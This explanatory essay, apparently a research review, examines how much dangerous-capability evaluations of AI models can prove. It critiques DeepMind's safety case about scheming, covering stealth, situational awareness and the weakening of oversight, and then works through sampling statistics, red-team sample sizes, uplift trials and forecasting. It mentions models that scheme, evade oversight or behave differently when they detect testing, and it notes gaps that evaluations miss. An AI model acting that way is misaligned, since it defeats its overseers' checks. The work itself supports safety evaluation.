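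The reviewers then looked for routes to severe harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness, and described three that begin with an employee's mistake. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live operation. The assistant changes some configuration settings along with the code, a colleague approves the change, and under normal load the new settings cause a cascading failure for cloud customers such as airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs only the ability to write and modify code. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary in each scenario, and they rate the scenarios as moderately plausible without additional safeguards.

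The reviewers also point out that a model's environment can make up for abilities it lacks. A prompt may contain the facts that a model would otherwise need situational awareness to work out. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. DeepMind had considered sabotage of code, research and decisions, and the reviewers found no argument that these were the only kinds.

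For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if it were true than if it were false, and they answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks and that current models do not reliably display the particular situationally aware behaviours that the tests measured. They found only weak support for the broad claims that the model lacks the stealth and the awareness that would matter in deployment. Even conclusive evidence for the broad claims would not settle whether severe harm requires those abilities.

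### DeepMind's best reply

DeepMind's best reply is that its safety case covers only harm from scheming, so many of these objections concern a claim it did not make. The safety case repeatedly refers to severe harm "via scheming", and elsewhere DeepMind treats mistakes as a separate category of risk. A cloud outage caused by a careless engineer would then belong in a different safety case. Scheming is covert by definition, so it requires some stealth, and a model can hardly hide from its overseers without some awareness that they exist. DeepMind had also acknowledged several of the objections, including that agents may act too fast for people to follow, may have more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee, and may receive weaker oversight.

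This is a good answer to the accidents, but it limits the certificate to scheming. The main claim in the safety case was broader, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the argument includes that assumption, failures of oversight are relevant after all.

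The definition of scheming also supports only the claim that a schemer needs some stealth, while DeepMind's argument depends on it needing top human-level stealth. A less stealthy model might succeed if it works quickly, does a large volume of work or is weakly overseen. The safety case would classify a moderately stealthy model as unable to cause severe harm, even though it might scheme successfully.

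### Threats that nobody thought of

DeepMind's reviewers could name routes that the safety case had left out. In *Declare and Justify*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute require threat modelling to include threats that evaluators did not consider but that an AI system might find.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a companion paper, explains why such threats are likely. AI systems learn from different data than people do, and in different ways, so they may have unexpected strengths. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that human experts miss. And if a system can learn new abilities by itself, it no longer has a fixed set of abilities that an evaluator could list.

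How complete a list has to be depends on who might cause the harm. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart require only that evaluators find every threat that malicious users could find and exploit. They think evaluators can probably find more than amateurs can, but may not match a nation-state, whose abilities are hard to judge because information about them is secret. If the model's weights are public, attackers and evaluators are in much the same position. Evaluators could therefore meet this standard in principle, although Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats. The threats from a misaligned system acting on its own are not limited to those human attackers could think of, and Barnett and Thiergart do not know how anyone could justify the claim that evaluators have found them all.

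Unknown threats are possible for every model, even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that nobody treats as a catastrophic risk. This possibility means that a list leaves some risk uncovered, but an evaluator needs other information about the model to say how much.

### Skills that a model picks up in use

A list can also fail because a system may gain an ability after testing. Language models can learn from material in the prompt without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that has some of the component skills of a dangerous capability, where it is difficult to predict whether the system could acquire the others from context. A system that narrowly fails every component test may look safe but still be able to reach the required level by learning from context.

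Suppose a route to harm needs three skills, the model has two of them, and there is a 20 percent chance that a user's documents would teach it the third. The risk on that route is then 20 percent, but an evaluator using a checklist would record it as zero. If two skills were missing, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being taught, the risk would be 4 percent. But one manual might teach both, and then the risk could be as high as 20 percent. So an evaluator who relies on a missing factor needs to know how far below the required level the model is, and whether the material that would close the gap is easy to get.

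### Steps that every route must pass

If an AI harm required a particular factor, just as yellow fever requires a particular virus, an evaluator could rule out the harm by showing that the factor was absent, without a complete list of factors. But it is hard to know that a factor is necessary without first listing every route to the harm.

The way a system was built sometimes shows that it lacks a capability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, whose architecture and training data show, without any test, that it cannot process audio. This rules out any harm that requires the model itself to process audio. However, a user could connect GPT-2 to a speech-to-text program, so the conclusion holds only for the model, not for every system built around it. Balesni and colleagues also warn that it becomes harder to argue from a system's lack of tools as systems gain autonomy, since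 a highly autonomous system might obtain the tools without its deployer intending it.

In other cases the step follows from the definition of the harm. To scheme, a model must be able to recognise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it achieves its own. It must also be able to choose a response, such as biding its time, evading oversight or changing the other party's goals, and carry it out. Balesni and colleagues call this scheming reasoning and treat it as a prerequisite for all harmful behaviour by scheming models. An evaluator who could show that a model lacks this ability would therefore not have to foresee how it might scheme.

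They make one exception, for cases where a malicious person or another AI system fine-tunes a model to insert vulnerabilities into critical infrastructure. This could happen even if the model could never have thought of the plan itself. The scheming threat model is meant to cover this outcome, but the reasoning would have come from outside the model. Developers who rely on the absence of scheming reasoning must therefore also argue that nobody can tamper with the model in this way.

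In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss properties that could make an autonomous system dangerous, but they decline to treat them as a universal checklist because people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

A step that the architecture or the definition makes unavoidable is therefore the best available answer to the completeness problem, though the resulting certificate is narrow. If the only evidence that a skill is necessary is that every known attack has required it, the claim is no stronger than the list of known attacks.

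### What a weak model probably cannot do

Where no step is unavoidable, a defender of checklists can still argue from correlation, provided that abilities occur together in existing models. Balesni and colleagues leave room for this argument by allowing low scores on existing tasks to substitute for missing tasks, but they caution that transfer between related tasks is often not straightforward.

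Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

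Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in AI benchmark scores a single factor explains, as psychologists do with human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half in the data behind Epoch's capability index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75 percent, based on 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. He gives a typical range of 40 to 60 percent for human tests. The three AI figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different methods, models and benchmarks, but all of them point to a large general factor.

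A simple calculation shows what such a factor could be worth to an evaluator. Suppose an unlisted ability becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above the average model, a level that 16 percent of models reach. Assume that both the ability and the general factor follow a normal distribution. If the factor explains a share $v$ of the variance in the ability, and a model's general score is $g$ standard deviations from the average, the chance that the ability is dangerous is

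$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - g\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{1 - v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for three models.

| Share of variance explained | General score 1 SD below average | Average general score | General score 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 8% | 34% |
| 75% | 0.01% | 2% | 39% |
| 90% | less than 0.01% | 0.1% | 44% |

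The correlation argument works very well for a weak model. With half the variance explained, the risk from the unlisted ability falls from 16 percent to less than 1 percent, even though nobody has thought to test for it. This is probably the main reason nobody worries about GPT-2.

For a strong model, the same correlation raises the risk to 34 percent or more. Developers run dangerous-capability tests mainly on their newest and strongest models, so the correlation tends to raise the risk in the cases that matter most. If such a model does well on general benchmarks but fails the listed dangerous tasks, general weakness cannot explain its failures. The evaluator needs a more specific explanation, and it is an open question whether that explanation extends to unlisted abilities.

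The published correlations may also overstate how closely abilities are related among models of the same generation. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlations also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the large common factor partly as a weakness of current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

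Even these data contain exceptions to the general pattern. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of code generation and a test of difficult general knowledge. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group has only four models, so he does not regard the change as statistically confirmed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but also finds leftover links between benchmarks with related content, such as mathematics benchmarks.

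Epoch AI found a second, smaller component in its data, on the border of statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks (acting over many steps, for example by operating a computer) and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness". This is probably because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

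How much can be inferred from a low general score depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. A low general score is evidence about every ability, including those missing from the checklist, if the deep explanation is right, but only about abilities that developers usually train together if the contingent one is. Somebody could build a system with one dangerous skill and little else, much as AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else.

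To tell the two apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual for them. Evaluators could run a version of this check on their own batteries by leaving out one dangerous ability they already know how to test, predicting each model's score on it from the remaining tests, and comparing the prediction with the real result. Repeating this for every ability on the list would show how well the battery predicts abilities it omits, at least for abilities that somebody has thought of.

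## How much does a run of tests with no dangerous result prove?

Even if the evaluator's list is complete and there is a good test for each ability on it, a model that fails every test may still have one of those abilities. The ability may appear only occasionally, and the evaluator may have stopped testing too soon to see it.

Sampling theory deals with this problem, most simply for a single ability. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous result on one trial, where a trial is one attempt at a task drawn at random from the tasks that matter. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them come out negative is

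$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that solves one task in a hundred has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 50 challenges in the infrastructure battery.

### The rule of three

The evaluator does not know $p$ but can work out how large it could be before a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 percent, then

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

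The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of $n$ patients suffers a complication, a doctor can be 95 percent confident that the risk is at most 3 in $n$.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The largest series was still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000, and the smallest with a risk as high as 12 in 100.

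For the 50 infrastructure challenges, the exact bound is 5.8 percent. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a larger public test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At that rate, a million comparable uses would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. AdvBench measures a model's willingness to comply as well as its ability, but the arithmetic is the same. The bound falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so an evaluator would need three million trials without a harmful answer to get it down to one in a million.

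The 95 percent figure means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no dangerous result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior knowledge can matter. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old one. If the doctors had instead started out expecting the two agents to be about equally risky, and had been 95 percent sure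 that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 percent, the same result would give a 95 percent bound of 0.11 percent.

An evaluator who tests a small, weak language model has this helpful kind of prior knowledge. For a model stronger than any before it, the prior knowledge is less reassuring and people will disagree about it. Using a neutral prior does not settle the disagreement, because statisticians have several and they give different answers. Winkler and colleagues find that after ten clean trials, such priors can put the bound anywhere from nearly zero to 24 percent.

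### What a clean run does to the odds

A likelihood ratio separates the contribution of the tests from the evaluator's earlier beliefs. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. The evaluator multiplies the old odds of danger by this number:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}.$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. If a dangerous model produces the dangerous result at a rate of $p$ per test and a safe one never does, the ratio for $n$ clean tests is $(1-p)^n$. In the medical example, an agent exactly as risky as the old one would have had a 78 percent chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. The ratio is therefore 0.78, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the new agent is harmless rather than as risky as the old one.

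*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor, so may have a commercial interest in how companies test their models. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it with a calculator. Kaur assumes the harm rates because few companies publish them.

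Kaur compares a model with harm rate $p$ to a better one with rate $rp$, and usually sets $r$ to one half because developers most often claim to have halved a risk. For $n$ clean trials the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

For a given number of tests, a run with no dangerous result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the worse of two models is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce such a run. An evaluator who initially thought the two models equally likely to be the one under test would lower the probability that it is the worse one from 50 to 44 percent. If the harm rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7 percent.

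Kaur's two theorems turn this into a boundary. Let $\tau$ be the likelihood ratio that the evaluator wants to reach, and $N$ the largest number of independent trials that anyone could afford. The boundary rate is

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Some feasible number of clean trials will reach the target if the harm rate is above $p_{\min}$ (the first theorem), but no feasible number will if the rate is below it (the second). With 100,000 trials and a target of only halving the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur claims that if a kind of harm is rarer than this, larger benchmarks will not help and the developer needs another kind of evidence, but does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare.

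The evaluator can set the target, $\tau$, by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts from even odds, $\tau$ should be 0.01. To meet that target, a clean run needs 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and about 92,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Kaur also calculates the probability of false certification, meaning that a model with a given harm rate comes through without a single harmful answer. These are some of the results:

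| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model produces a dangerous result on 1 in 100 prompts, testing it on 299 prompts is enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it as safe below 5 percent. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews have at least that many. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100.

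Kaur claims that, with 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. The calculation is correct, but the evidence is about which of two flawed models an evaluator is testing. The worse model should give about five harmful answers in 520 and the better one between two and three, so a clean run and a run with only one harmful answer both favor the better model. If the claim is that the model *cannot* produce the output, one reproducible example refutes it at any harm rate, as Kaur also points out.

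### Trials that are not independent

All these figures depend on the trials being independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a paraphrase of it too, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect". If prompts come in families of size $m$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

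$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly. If all 50 infrastructure challenges depended on the same trick, the correlation would be close to 1 and the battery would provide little more evidence than a single trial.

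Published reports often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. That gives a range of about 0.3 to 3 percent for the share of bad prompts. Users receive individual answers, though, and readers can't calculate the share of bad answers because the report omits how many of the 1,640 were bad.

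The same problem is more extreme with human red-teamers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start over, preferably a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt.

### Would the test have found the ability?

If a metal detector's battery is flat, its silence gives no information about what is buried, so people usually test it by waving it over a coin. Scientists call the coin a *positive control*. In an AI evaluation, the positive control is a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The evaluator runs the same procedure on it and records how often the ability shows up.

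Kaur brings this into the formula. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the procedure produces a dangerous result from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After $n$ independent runs without a dangerous result, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If an expert campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11, meaning that the campaign is about one-ninth as likely to fail against a dangerous model as against an acceptable one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence if the dangerous model gave a dangerous result in 1 in 1,000 trials and the acceptable model did so half as often. But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough by itself. If the campaign also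 succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would be unusual in either case, and the ratio would be 0.67, which is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

Without a reference model, $q_1$ is a guess. Suppose the evaluator believes the procedure finds the ability nine times in ten, but it actually does so three times in ten. If acceptable models never produce the dangerous result, one run with no dangerous result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, rather than the 0.1 the evaluator assumes. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate on them.

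*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly tells reviewers who read that a drug caused "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial that relies on patients to report a symptom unprompted will miss cases that an examination would find, however many patients take part.

Positive controls also leave statistical uncertainty. If the procedure works on the reference model in ten runs out of ten, it could still miss the ability up to 26 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. The reference must also resemble the model under test, and $q_1$ will be too high if the tested model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. No reference exists for an ability that no existing model has. Evaluators can ask human experts to do the tasks to show that they are possible, but this does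 not test the prompts and software meant to draw the ability out of a model.

### Putting the burden of proof on safety

Most scientific studies start by assuming that there is no effect, and researchers need strong evidence to reject that assumption. If an evaluator starts by assuming that a model is harmless, a short and careless set of tests will almost always fail to reject it. In their ICML 2026 paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the burden of proof. The evaluator fixes a threshold rate $p_0$, assumes that the model is at or above it, and may conclude that the rate is lower only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

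Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate is at least 5 percent. A model exactly at that threshold would fail all 50 infrastructure challenges 7.7 percent of the time, so 50 failures do not meet the usual standard, which allows at most a 5 percent chance of such a result. Failing 59 out of 59 would meet it. But requiring zero successes can also reject models well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would solve at least one of the 59 challenges 45 percent of the time and so be denied a certificate. If the evaluator instead runs 93 challenges and allows one success, that model passes 76 percent of the time, and the protection against dangerous models stays the same.

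An evaluator can also run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. The model passes if the ratio falls low enough and fails if it rises high enough; otherwise, the evaluator runs another trial. They find that this reduces the average number of trials by up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

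Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a 5 percent rate of dangerous results from a 1 percent rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. A test of fixed length needs 181 trials. By Wald's approximation, a sequential test, which can stop after any trial, takes about 110 trials on average when the model has the lower rate, and clears the model after 72 if none gives a dangerous result.

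Wald's method requires the evaluator to name a safe rate as well as a dangerous one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which considers the method for automated driving, objects that this choice can be arbitrary and greatly affects the amount of testing. In the worked case, a safe rate of 0.1 percent would let the model pass after 59 clean trials, while 2.5 percent would require 114. The evaluator should therefore choose the rates before seeing any results.

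### Testing several abilities at once

Real test batteries cover many abilities. Suppose one covers 20, each with its own threshold, and each test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a model that is above the threshold. Statisticians often correct for the number of tests, because 20 small chances of error can add up to a large one. Whether they add up here depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

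If the evaluator issues a certificate only when the model passes all 20 tests, and the certificate states that *none* of the abilities exceeds its threshold, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. The certificate is false only if some ability, for example the seventh, is above its threshold. The evaluator can then issue it only if the model wrongly passes the seventh test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring the model to pass the other 19 tests as well cannot make this more likely, whether or not the tests are correlated.

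The chance of error grows with the number of tests, however, if the evaluator publishes a separate verdict on each ability regardless of the other results. If 20 abilities are above their thresholds and each is tested independently with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one false verdict of "absent" is 64 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This lowers the permitted error for each test to 0.25 percent and raises the rule of three's bound after $n$ clean trials from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a less strict version based on the Simes correction.

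A developer who tests successive versions of a model and releases the first to pass also needs a correction. If 20 versions are all dangerous and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again 64 percent.

The joint certificate is hard for safe models to earn. If a safe model has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 36 percent of the time. The evaluator may be tempted to make the individual tests easier to pass, but would then lose the 5 percent guarantee.

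### A negative result from a laboratory

Counting clean trials works when the dangerous result never occurs. It is harder to show that a model makes no difference to something people can sometimes do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls this difference uplift, meaning how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Measuring uplift requires comparing two rates, each with its own uncertainty.

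*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 of them at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

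The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) achieved. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such low success rates. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they found, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A trial like this would therefore miss a real doubling about 64 percent of the time, and if AI had no effect, it would find no significant difference at least 95 percent of the time. This makes a non-significant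 result about 0.67 times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, and about 0.28 times as likely if AI triples them. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against such effects, since the AI group did slightly worse.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive. They concluded that uplift was probably modest and that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely.

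The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large average effect, but it cannot exclude a doubling. If the policy question were whether models at least double a novice's chances, a trial would have to show that the ratio is below two. With a baseline of around 6 percent and no true effect, it would need about 400 people per group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80 percent chance of showing this. That is five times as many as took part.

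Other measurements in the trial suggest that AI did help. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63 percent of the internet group (*p* = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for the trial's four tasks would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, so this difference would no longer count as significant. In a drug trial, that correction is cautious because it helps protect patients from a treatment that does not work, but in a safety trial it can make the conclusion less cautious by removing a warning sign.

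An average can also hide a few unusually capable users. If one novice in 50 could get far more out of a model than the rest, a group of 77 would include no such person 21 percent of the time. The participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, since newer models and better tools may help novices more.

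### Can evaluators forecast what they have not seen?

The analysis so far records only whether each trial produced a dangerous answer. A clean run of 1,000 trials therefore doesn't show whether the model was nowhere near a dangerous answer or narrowly avoided one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this missing information and use it to predict what will happen at a larger scale.

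A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the dangerous behaviour. A query that looks safe when tried once may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For a particular wording of the answer, an evaluator can calculate the probability directly from the model, without sampling. Otherwise, the evaluator samples many answers to the same query and counts how many show the behaviour.

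What matters in a large deployment is the most dangerous query, so the method looks at the upper end of the distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, far enough into the upper end, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

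Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of queries has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the straight line continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The evaluator has almost certainly seen no dangerous answers, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce one about once in 60 attempts.

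Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's models. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with results from the larger sets. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time across all these settings, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method Jones and colleagues used.

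These are good results for a forecast of something the test did not show, but they are not yet accurate enough for a certificate. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. An underestimate in one case out of three is also a lot for deciding whether a release is safe.

The method does not contradict Kaur's second theorem, which applies to a fixed way of scoring trials as harmful or harmless. Kaur notes that a more sensitive way of detecting harm can move a hazard across the boundary, and elicitation probabilities are one such way.

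The method works best where an evaluator can specify the dangerous answer in advance, which nobody can do for a new cyberattack that takes hours of work. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right 75 percent of the time. The models had also learned to refuse to discuss the substances in the experiments, so the forecasts mostly predict how often refusals fail. They are little help in judging a model that never had the knowledge.

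Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six, and a model in wide use may receive billions of queries a day. They expect the straight line to continue, but checking this would itself require something like a billion queries. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as the evaluator sent before it, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

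## Can a finite set of tests support a claim about every possible input?

A bound on the average rate of dangerous results still leaves open whether some untested input would produce one. Suppose a model takes 30 on-off settings as its input, so that there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible inputs, and suppose 1,000 of them trigger a dangerous result. An evaluator who tries 100,000 inputs at random has about a 9 percent chance of finding one:

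$$1-\left(1-\frac{1000}{2^{30}}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.09.$$

Suppose 1,000 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs trigger a dangerous behaviour, and an evaluator tests 100,000 inputs at random without finding any of them. The rule of three then gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the share of inputs that trigger the behaviour. The bound is correct in this case, but it would also allow about 32,000 triggering inputs. The evaluator would need about 3.2 million queries for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If only one input triggered the behaviour, the same chance would require testing 95 percent of all possible inputs.

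### Defining a claim about a whole family of tasks

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a finite number of tests can support a claim about every possible input. It defines a task as a distribution over items, such as questions or prompts, together with a judge that scores the model's output. In the paper's arithmetic example, each pair of numbers is a separate task, and the judge records whether the model gets the sum wrong. The task family $\mathcal{T}$ contains every task the claim covers, and for addition it is infinite.

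A capability, in their sense, is any quantity that depends only on the distribution of the model's scores on the tasks in the family. If $\mu_t(f)$ is the average score of model $f$ on task $t$, one capability is the full list of averages and another is the worst of them, $\sup_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mu_t(f)$. This definition covers more than abilities, since it also includes how reliably a model refuses harmful requests.

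An evaluation protocol consists of a rule for choosing queries, which may take earlier answers into account, and a method for turning the answers into an estimate $\hat{C}$. The evaluator cannot retrain the model or look inside it. The protocol succeeds if, for every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$,

$$\Pr\big(d(\hat{C},\, C_{\mathcal{T}}(f)) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $C_{\mathcal{T}}(f)$ is the true value, $d$ measures the distance between the two, $\varepsilon$ is the error the evaluator will tolerate and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a larger one. Because the protocol has to work for every model in the class, it must also work for the model best suited to defeating it. The smaller the class, the easier this is. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family, so their negative results apply even to an evaluator with a complete list of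 tasks.

### Many environments at once

The positive result concerns averages. A model may serve schools, hospitals and software companies, each of which sends it a different mix of inputs. The evaluator wants to estimate the average failure rate in each of $m$ such environments to within $\varepsilon$.

If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows at least in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. Finding only the worst failure rate is no easier, because any of the environments could be the worst.

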